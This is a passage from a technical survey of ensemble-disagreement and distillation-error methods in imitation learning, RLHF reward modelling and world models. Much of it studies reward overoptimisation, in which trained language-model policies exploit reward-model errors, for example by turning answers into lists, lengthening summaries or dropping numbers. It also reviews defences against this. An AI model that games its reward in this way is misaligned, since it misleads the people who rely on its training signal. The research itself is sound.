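When Li and colleagues computed the same reward from the original observations instead of the compressed states, it worked slightly worse on a task with few input dimensions and failed completely on one with many. This suggests that RED needs a good encoder to work well on complex observations.

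### Autoencoders as guides for exploration

An agent can also use demonstrations as hints while it learns from a task reward. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) trains several autoencoders on the states an expert visited, but not on the expert's actions. Each autoencoder has a narrow middle layer, so it can reproduce only the patterns it has learned. Another network sets the weight of each autoencoder's output for a given state.

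The agent receives a bonus when the combined reproduction error $L$ is small:

$$\text{bonus} = \kappa\,\min\!\left(1,\; \exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}\right)\right).$$

The bonus has its full value $\kappa$ when the error is below $L_{\min}$ and is close to zero at $L_{\max}$. The constant $c$ controls how steeply it falls in between. With the settings for Ant, an error only 0.0007 above $L_{\min}$ halves the bonus.

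Malomgré and Simoens kept every fifth state from one to ten demonstrations per robot. The bonus-only agents in the table, and in some cases the agents with both rewards, also practised from demonstrated states before training. The agents with only the task reward did not:

| Robot | Task reward only | Bonus only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 101 | 321 | 330 |
| Hopper | 2,946 | 2,994 | 3,643 |
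| Walker2d | 4,201 | 4,841 | 4,776 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,217 | −326 | 9,867 |
| Ant | 3,604 | 4,612 | 5,282 |

The combination beat the task reward alone on four robots. On HalfCheetah, the autoencoders recognised expert-like states near the starting position but not much beyond it, so the agent stayed near the start. With weaker demonstrations, agents trained with both rewards outperformed the demonstrator on all three robots tested, which shows the benefit of including a task reward.

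How well the bonus works depends heavily on its threshold, $L_{\min}$. When Malomgré and Simoens trained Ant on the bonus alone, raising $L_{\min}$ from 0.006 to 0.03 lowered the task score from 4,139 to −1,813. The total bonus stayed at about 920, so the failure could not be detected from the bonus. In a small grid world, increasing the number of autoencoders to 5 or 11 helped the model recognise the expert's path but also led it to treat more distant areas as expert-like.

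A bonus based only on the state can change which policy is best, because different policies visit different states. Malomgré and Simoens argue that it can't, but their own example shows that it can. In a row of six states, the first three and the last each give a bonus of 1, and the last also gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that goes back and forth between the first two states forever collects about 100, while one that goes straight to the end collects less than 14. The bonus therefore has to fade during training for the agent to end up optimising the task.

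### Distillation error or ensemble variance

RED and DRIL differ even in very wide networks, where distillation error is equivalent to ensemble variance. RED's predictor takes both the state and the action as input, so its error corresponds to disagreement among networks that also take both. DRIL instead measures disagreement among networks that take only the state and predict the action.

Suppose every demonstration shows a car driving straight on an empty road, and the learner reaches an empty road of a different colour. The cloned policies may all correctly predict "straight", and DRIL then rewards the learner for driving straight. RED may penalise the same step because the state looks new. Its stricter test guards against clones that agree on the wrong action, but it can also discourage harmless differences. A wrong action may also have little effect on RED's error when the state has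 many more dimensions than the action, as in Ant, where only 8 of the 119 inputs describe the action.

RED trains one network where DRIL normally trains five, but this may save little time when the networks are small. In an earlier version of their comparison, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank used dropout for DRIL instead of five separate networks. On Hopper, they measured 21 seconds of preparation for RED and 30 for DRIL, followed by about 2,000 seconds of reinforcement learning for each. RED used 1,041 megabytes of memory and DRIL used 604. Training fewer networks should matter more with large image encoders.

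The same version compared the two rewards using PPO, with every twentieth step of the demonstrations and without DRIL's cloning updates:

| Robot | RED | DRIL's reward | Cloning | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 403 | 414 | 629 | 571 |
| HalfCheetah | −1,374 | −1,416 | 509 | 787 |
| Hopper | 641 | 762 | 1,006 | 1,078 |
| Walker2D | 548 | 591 | 220 | 1,107 |

RED and DRIL differ little compared with the variation across the five training runs. Both failed on HalfCheetah and beat cloning only on Walker2D. These results give no reason to prefer one reward over the other on simple robots, and they suggest trying cloning first.

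RED can make an input that no demonstration covers look familiar, as false agreement does in an ensemble. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), which builds an adversarial reward from a frozen random network, notes that training leaves the predictor largely unconstrained outside the support. The predictor can therefore match the target on such an input, which makes the error small.

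The choice of $\sigma$ is another weakness. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank point out that $\sigma = 0$ best satisfies the advice to make the reward close to 1 on the demonstrations, but it makes the reward 1 everywhere. They instead set $\sigma$ using the median of distances computed on the expert's data. Comparing the rewards for demonstrations with those for random behaviour also helps, as Malomgré and Simoens suggest for their thresholds. The reward is too permissive if random behaviour also scores highly, and too strict if the demonstrations score poorly.

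## Subtracting disagreement from a learned reward

A reward model, like a cloned policy, is less reliable on inputs unlike its training data. Subtracting ensemble disagreement from the reward is meant to keep the policy being trained from exploiting the reward model's errors on such inputs.

Most experiments on this idea date from 2023 and 2024 and used small language models. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reinforcement learning for language models has since moved towards verifiable rewards. Learned rewards still matter for tasks that no program can check, such as creative writing.

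### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, with a final layer that outputs a single number instead of predicting the next word. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, write the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) = \phi^\top e(x,y),$$

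where $e(x,y)$ is the embedding of the prompt and response in the language model's last layer, and $\phi$ is a list of learned weights.

The Bradley-Terry model turns the scores of two responses to the same prompt into a probability that people prefer the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

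The comparisons show which response people preferred, but not by how much. Widening the score gap in a correctly ranked pair from 3 to 10 reduces the loss on that pair only from 0.049 to 0.00005, so the data do little to limit how high a score can go. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the errors in the scores can therefore grow without bound even if the model fits the comparisons perfectly.

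### How optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy itself, usually to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The second term, the KL penalty, charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price. The policy that maximises this objective is

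$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Because the score is in the exponent, an inflated score can make a rare response common. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one of them 5 points above the rest, and the starting policy produces it once in a thousand times. The optimal policy produces it 13% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward depends exponentially on the reward model's errors.

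A larger $\beta$ limits the damage, but it restricts the policy just as much where the reward model is right. Subtracting disagreement could in principle lower the reward only where the scores are doubtful.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2.$$

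They trace the variance penalty to earlier work in reinforcement learning, including DRIL and a method that penalizes uncertainty in dynamics models.

In the following example, one of five members has a fault that makes it score a poor response at 6:

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
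| Poor | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 6.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The poor response has the higher mean reward. Averaging over five members divides one member's error by five, but optimizing the policy can offset this by finding a response with a larger error.

Taking the minimum of the members' scores protects against overestimates as long as at least one member does not overestimate the response. The method has no parameter to tune, but a single member that underrates a good response can keep the policy from producing that response. The minimum also tends to fall as the ensemble grows. If the members' scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 20 is 1.9 below.

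With the variance penalty, a policy can still gain by raising one member's score, but only up to a point. Differentiating $R_{\text{var}}$ with respect to $R_i$ gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[1 - 2\lambda\,(R_i - R_{\text{mean}})\right],$$

which turns negative once that member's score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. The limit is 1 point for $\lambda = 0.5$ and 5 points for $\lambda = 0.1$. Because the variance has squared units, a $\lambda$ chosen for one set of reward models may not suit another. Subtracting the standard deviation instead of the variance avoids this problem.

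Taking the minimum across members also requires removing the arbitrary constant that training on comparisons leaves in each member's scores. Otherwise, the member with the lowest constant could set the minimum every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres the scores around zero.

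### Tests against a synthetic true reward

Measuring overoptimisation requires the true reward of thousands of responses, which would be expensive to collect from people. Coste and colleagues used a design from Gao and colleagues in which a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges. Their 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and they trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

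Each ensemble had five members. All five started from the same pretrained language model and trained on the same data, so they differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples.

With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ensemble methods (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold score over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, but the other two methods showed no overoptimisation.

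Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

The variance penalty helped by limiting how far the policy moved into responses that the ensemble members disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO maximised the mean score, but to only about 1.2 times with the variance penalty.

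Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked well. Ensembles also helped when the reward models and datasets were larger.

The design leaves out systematic bias in human judgments, which is an important source of error. If people tend to overrate long or confident answers, the gold model can learn the same bias, and the experiment then counts it as part of the true reward. Random label flips are also easier to handle than systematic mistakes, because they don't favour any particular kind of response.

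### Pretraining makes members differ more

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences to test whether the source of the differences between ensemble members matters. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using different random seeds, which also changed the text each model saw. They fine-tuned each model five times on the preference data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

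These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. But given 16 responses to the same prompt, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different responses highest more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty.

The researchers compared ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five from different runs. For summaries of Reddit posts chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling, the table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the starting policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and the ensembles used the mean:

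| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Using different pretraining runs helped more than using different fine-tuning seeds, but required much more compute for training. With reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell during optimisation against a single reward model. It fell less often with a fine-tuning ensemble and least often with a pretraining ensemble.

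That larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some errors with the models it was judging. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge, they found more overoptimisation. With this judge, ensembles still beat single models on summaries and assistant responses. The two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant responses chosen by best-of-$n$ sampling.

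The rule for combining scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse, unlike in Coste and colleagues' results with noisy labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also found no rule clearly better than the others. The study used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The chosen answer was correct 10.0% of the time with the mean and 10.8% with either the minimum or an uncertainty penalty, a difference well within the margin of error. The answers came from a very small model that was right only 3% of the time, so the test could not detect small differences.

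One explanation that fits all three studies is that pessimism helps when individual ensemble members make large errors that the others don't share. Such errors are more likely with small models or noisy labels. Consistent with this, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the more conservative rules did slightly better than the mean for their smaller reward models on the Reddit task.

### Faults that every member shares

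Even ensembles from different pretraining runs rewarded some of the same bad habits. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five:

- Assistant responses turned into lists. About 8% of the responses in the human data had this format, compared with roughly half after training.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest stretch of text these summaries shared with the original post also doubled.
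- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The same summaries left out numbers, which made them less specific and so harder to get wrong.

The summaries grew longer partly because people slightly preferred longer ones, a preference that training greatly exaggerated. But lists were about equally common in the responses people preferred and those they rejected, so the reward models' higher scores for lists must have another source. In both cases, every ensemble member rewarded the pattern, so there was little disagreement to subtract.

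Afrin and Shihab make the limitation precise by splitting each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and an independent part $u_i$ of its own. With $k$ members,

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{k}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

If the shared and independent parts of each member's error both have a variance of 0.5, the error of the ensemble mean has a variance of 1 with one member, 0.6 with five and 0.505 with a hundred. Disagreement depends only on the independent part, so with five members it is 0.4 whether the shared part has a variance of 0.5 or 50.

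No other calculation on the scores can detect the shared error either. Suppose all the members score long answers 2 points higher than short ones. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are 2 points better or the members all have the same fault. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues reach a matching result for the trained policy. As the number $k$ of independently drawn reward models grows, a policy trained on their mean approaches the true reward of one trained on their expected score, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. The policy ends up as good as one trained on the true reward if the expected score is correct, but learns the bias if the score is biased.

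Models from different developers may still share faults that a policy can exploit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average log-probability the models assigned to answering "Yes" when evaluating a solution. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. All four were general language models, and one was the policy itself. Because the reward was an average, the experiment does not show how the minimum would have performed.

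Baldo and colleagues instead have a language model periodically read samples of the policy's output during training and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score but eventually lowered results on external benchmarks. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The gains remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. The method can catch a fault that every reward model shares, but only if the language model recognises it as a fault.

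### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of large reward models takes up a lot of memory because every member has to score every response during training. Sharing one encoder among the members can reduce this. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter language model and used the lowest of their scores (*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, 2024). In PPO, this reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models. The heads needed one pass through the preference data, compared with three for the separate models.

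This result is surprising because three linear heads on the same features can differ only a little. The test may partly explain it. The gold model was a larger member of the same model family and may have shared the smaller models' mistakes, in which case the gold score would not have revealed them.

Zhang and colleagues need only one reward model. They assume that the embeddings are good enough to use on new responses and that most of the uncertainty lies in the final weights $\phi$. They measure it as

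$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \alpha I + \sum_j e_j e_j^\top,$$

where the sum covers the embeddings $e_j$ of all the responses in the preference data, $\alpha$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the scale.

Suppose the embeddings have two dimensions, $\alpha = b = 1$, and the data consist of 100 responses with the embedding (1, 0). Then $M$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal. The uncertainty $U$ is about 0.1 for another response at (1, 0) and 1 for a response at (0, 1), a direction the data do not cover. If the kernel test of an expert's support is applied to the embeddings, the squared length of its leftover vector equals $U^2$, up to a constant factor and a small correction for $\alpha$.

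Zhang and colleagues also apply pessimism to the policy's average reward, by looking for the one set of reward model weights within the uncertainty range that makes this average lowest. A penalty on each response instead assumes the worst about every response separately, even if no single reward model could be that wrong about all of them.

Suppose one plausible reward model scores two responses 2 and 0, another scores them 0 and 2, and the policy produces each response half the time. Taking the minimum score for each response gives an average reward of 0, but the policy's average is 1 under either model. To keep the method from being too cautious, the researchers also subtract the score of a reference response, such as one written by a person, so the policy only has to do better than the reference under the worst-case weights.

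They call the full method AdvPO and tested it on Llama models with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4 and human labellers to compare responses. The table shows wins and losses in percent, and the rest were ties:

| Comparison | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 – 20 | 75 – 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 36 – 25 | 55 – 39 |
| AdvPO against an ensemble of three 3B models | 43 – 31 | 77 – 20 |
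| Same uncertainty, penalty per response, against PPO | 34 – 27 | 50 – 30 |
| Same uncertainty, penalty per response, against the ensemble | 40 – 31 | 64 – 26 |

Much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO on summaries came from the reference responses, since its lead fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO had them too. Each member of the ensemble was also less than half the size of AdvPO's reward model, to keep the total number of parameters similar. The comparison therefore shows that one larger model used memory better than three smaller ones. It doesn't show that the embedding formula measures uncertainty better than disagreement does.

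On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, *RewardUQ* compared four uncertainty estimates: an ensemble of heads, an ensemble of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a shared model), dropout, and a Bayesian version of the final layer, which resembles the formula above. No method was best throughout. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and the two methods that keep the encoder fixed improved considerably when that encoder came from an existing reward model instead of a general language model. The study did not train policies, so it doesn't show which estimate best prevents overoptimisation.

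Other recent work also tries to use one reward model instead of an ensemble. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) build each score from a small number of non-negative factors. This is intended to estimate uncertainty and to suppress biases towards length or style. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a reward model that predicts quantiles of the reward in GRPO training, and compares it with baselines that include ensembles and dropout.

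### Pessimism without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to give the reward that the policy implies:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, so the policy's own probabilities can replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry model. DPO can still overoptimise, because the implied reward is as unreliable outside the data as an explicit one.

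Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) introduce an ensemble method, PEPO, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. PEPO splits the comparisons into $L$ separate parts and trains one policy on each, using low-rank adapters on a shared model. It then takes the minimum of the policies' implied rewards. Apart from a correction that puts the ensemble members on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any member gives it.

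Suppose the first member gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The minimums for each response are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Dividing by 0.8 gives final probabilities of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The third response ends up at 0.125, well below the second member's 0.3, because the first member gave it only 0.1.

PEPO can sample from this policy without listing every possible response, which would be impossible for a real prompt. It draws a response from one member, then accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives that response divided by the probability the chosen member gives it. In the example, it accepts 80% of draws. If the members put their probability on different responses, sampling is slow because most draws are rejected. The larger experiments therefore used a faster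 approximation that combines the members one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The guarantee concerns how well the data cover a good policy $\pi^*$. For a single prompt, the relevant quantity is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$ is how often response $y$ appears in the data. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. PEPO's shortfall compared with $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors. For DPO, the corresponding limit depends on the worst-covered policy of all. If some response appears once in a million times, the coefficient is at least a million, even if no good policy would ever use that response. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO also depend only on a good policy's coverage, but they require knowledge of how the responses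 in the data were generated.

The theorem applies only when the prompts and responses form a finite list and the method learns about each one separately. These assumptions exclude the failure that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, in which all the members generalise in the same wrong way. The theorem also requires an impractical number of members. For ten prompts with ten possible responses each, a 95% guarantee takes 35 members.

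In the experiments, two or three were enough. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed steady. Barla and colleagues also compared PEPO with two earlier pessimistic methods, taking each at its best epoch:

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
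| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Larger ensembles did worse on two of the models because each member had less training data. Coste and colleagues avoided this trade-off by training every member on all the comparisons.

PEPO's members can train in parallel, each on its own share of the data, but generating text is slower than with DPO because every member has to evaluate it. PEPO also doesn't produce a single network that a developer could train further, so it suits only the last stage of training.

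## Testing whether the disagreement can be trusted

Disagreement can fail without any outward sign. The reward in CarRacing stayed near +1 while the car was off the track, and reward models with a shared fault agreed on the scores it inflated. Anyone who wants to rely on an ensemble therefore has to compare its disagreement with errors measured in some other way. Four checks cover most of what can go wrong:

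1. Measure the rank correlation between disagreement and true error on held-out data. A low value means that the ensemble can't tell hard predictions from easy ones, even in familiar conditions.
2. Repeat the measurement over rollouts of several steps. A drop means that disagreement works for single predictions but not for the imagined trajectories a planner compares.
3. Count how often disagreement passes the chosen threshold on familiar data. This false-alarm rate shows what the caution costs and gives a baseline for judging other alarms.
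4. Change the environment deliberately, and compare the change in disagreement with the change in error. This tests whether the ensemble can warn of situations its training data did not contain.

A dynamics model's true error is measured against a simulator or a recorded next state. For cloned policies, it can be measured against expert actions in held-out demonstrations, and for reward models, against new human judgements. One deliberate change to test reward models with could be reformatting a response as a list without changing its content.

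*Nothing to Disagree About*, by Khan and Šiljak (2026), includes all four checks on one ensemble. They studied DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen image encoder. Its predictor, a small trained network, predicts the features of the next frame from the robot's actions and the features of the last three frames. In the test task, Push-T, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Khan and Šiljak trained three predictors on bootstrap samples of recorded episodes and measured disagreement as the spread of their predictions.

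They also trained a probe, a small network that reads the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance, in pixels, between the position the probe reads from a predicted frame and the block's position in the simulator. The block is 120 pixels across in the frame.

### Ranking errors one step ahead

The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank $n$ predictions once by disagreement and once by error, and let $\delta_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of prediction $i$. Without ties,

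$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The result is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Khan and Šiljak found a correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error for predictions one step ahead in familiar conditions. A prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than one from the rest 80% of the time. Part of this relationship came from the block's motion, because both error and disagreement were higher when the block moved fast. After adjusting for how far the block moved, the correlation was still 0.41.

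Dynamics models that take a short list of numbers as input can do better. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) tested ensembles on data from policies other than those that supplied the training data. The ensemble's standard deviation, which also included the noise each member predicted, correlated with error at 0.82 for one simulated robot and 0.79 for another. Another formula, the divergence of one member from the rest, reached only 0.03 and 0.11 on the same ensembles. A poor result may therefore come from the formula rather than the ensemble.

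The choice of test data matters as much. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested five predictors over frozen image features, a design close to Khan and Šiljak's, on a simulated running robot. The correlation between disagreement and error in the predicted features was 0.678 on data from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 on data from random behaviour, with a confidence interval that included zero. When Vakalis varied the starting situations and the actions separately, moving either away from the trained policy's behaviour weakened the correlation, which a test on that policy's data alone would not have shown.

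An equal mix of disagreement and a measure of distance from the training data ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone for these five predictors. On two other kinds of world model, the same mix ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone, which had correlations of 0.776 and 0.417. The mix therefore needs to be tested again on each new model.

Vakalis measured these errors in features, but planning requires an estimate of the errors in the quantities the task depends on. In another of Vakalis's experiments, three world models of the running robot predicted an action's effect on the features in nearly the right direction. But the part of the predicted effect that determined the robot's speed was almost at right angles to the true one and about twice as large.

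### Ranking errors over imagined rollouts

Error and disagreement both tend to grow as a model predicts further ahead, so pooling the steps can make disagreement look useful when it isn't. Suppose two predictions at step 1 have errors of 1 and 2 and disagreements of 0.2 and 0.1, while two at step 10 have errors of 10 and 20 and disagreements of 2 and 1. Within each step, the prediction with the larger error has the smaller disagreement, yet the correlation over all four is +0.6.

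In Khan and Šiljak's data, the step number alone ranked pooled errors as well as disagreement did, so they computed the correlation between disagreement and error separately at each step. When the predictors ran on their own earlier predictions, as they do inside a planner, this correlation fell from 0.56 at step 1 to 0.22 by step 15. The probability that a prediction from the quarter with the largest errors had higher disagreement than one from the rest fell from 77% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

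Pooling different rollouts can mislead in the same way, because some rollouts are harder than others throughout. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robotic world model and found a pooled correlation of 0.605, which fell to 0.419 with both the rollout and the step held constant. Disagreement was still informative there, but it was better at distinguishing rollouts than at finding the bad moments within one.

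The test is harder when disagreement serves as a penalty, because training pushes the policy toward the model's errors. Lu and colleagues reproduced this by training policies inside their models without a penalty and selecting those whose returns the models overestimated most. They then replayed each imagined step in the simulator to measure its error. The correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 for the first robot and remained at 0.79 for the other.

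In recurrent world models, the type Plan2Explore uses, disagreement can even fall as errors accumulate. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trained such models on four simulated control tasks and measured disagreement among five predictors. It compared 50-step imagined rollouts with the simulator's results for the same actions. The error in the robots' body positions kept growing, but disagreement did not. In rollouts that began in unfamiliar states, disagreement started high and soon fell to the level for familiar states.

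Berger and colleagues suggest that imagined rollouts drift towards states that the training data covered well. For example, an imagined robot that has begun to fall might be running normally a few steps later. The predictors would then agree, even though the real robot would be on the ground. The models also overestimated the reward, which makes sense if the well-covered states came mostly from a successful policy.

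Berger and colleagues inferred this drift from inspecting two-dimensional plots, and they call the evidence qualitative. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so some of the later fall could be regression to the mean. That can't explain why disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states while the error grew. Khan and Šiljak saw no such drift in DINO-WM, where disagreement rose steadily over 50 steps but ranked the errors poorly.

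### Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A threshold turns disagreement into a decision. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, choose one for a safety filter, a program that overrides a robot's action when a world model predicts danger or its ensemble disagrees too much. They use conformal prediction, a way of setting limits from held-out data:

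1. Set aside some trajectories from the same source as the training data.
2. For each trajectory, find the level of disagreement that only a small share of its steps exceed, say 10%.
3. Sort these levels and take one near the top as the threshold. With 100 trajectories and a tolerance of 5%, it is the 96th smallest.

A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of exceeding the threshold on at most 10% of its steps. The method counts whole trajectories rather than individual steps because neighbouring steps depend on each other.

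In a simulated driving task, the filter with this threshold recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly rejected 7% of safe ones. It recognised 43% of unsafe states when the threshold was 0.3 higher, and wrongly rejected 15% of safe states when the threshold was 0.3 lower.

The guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data and sets no minimum for how many bad predictions the threshold catches. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong about a step the filter classifies as familiar.

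It also matters whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per rollout. If the rate were 5% per step and steps were independent, 92% of 50-step rollouts would contain at least one false alarm.

### Changing the environment

Khan and Šiljak changed the simulator partway through 200 rollouts and compared each with an identical rollout without the change. The predictors worked one step ahead from three real frames. In a rollout imagined from the first frame alone, a later change never reaches their inputs, so it can't affect their predictions. The table shows how much each quantity was multiplied by the change:

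| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected shove of 80 pixels | 11.2 | 1.00, then 0.74 two steps later |
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Different lighting | 1.04 | 1.13 |

Changing the lighting had no effect on the block, and the 1.04 comes from the probe's errors on relit images. But the new lighting raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

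An alarm with a false-alarm rate of 5% went off in 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor and in 3% after the shove. In 200 rollouts, 2% is about four alarms, and ten would be normal, so the alarm rates alone are weak evidence that the signal is reversed. The fall in average disagreement is better established. The block moved almost twice as far per step on the slippery floor, which would normally raise disagreement. When Khan and Šiljak divided the steps into five groups by how far the block moved, disagreement fell in every group, to between 55% and 86% of its normal level.

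Disagreement seemed to fall as they raised the friction between pusher and block, but most of the fall disappeared when they again compared only steps with equal movement, so they did not count it as evidence.

### Members that ignore the same input

Once training ends, the ensemble's disagreement depends only on its members' inputs. A change in the environment can raise disagreement only if it alters a part of those inputs that the members use.

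Suppose three ensemble members predict that a push will move a block by 10, 11 and 12 pixels, and on the normal floor it moves 11. On a slippery floor the block is already sliding at 15 pixels per step, so it moves 26. If no member uses the block's speed, they still predict 10, 11 and 12. The error of their average rises from 0 to 15 pixels, but the variance stays at 0.67. Adding more members trained the same way would not correct this false agreement.

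Khan and Šiljak tested whether their predictors had this fault. They first checked whether the features contained evidence of the slippery floor. A classifier given the same three-frame windows scored a slippery window above a normal one 77% of the time, so the features contained some evidence. For the change in friction, the figure was only 60%, compared with 88% from the raw images, so the frozen encoder had lost much of that evidence.

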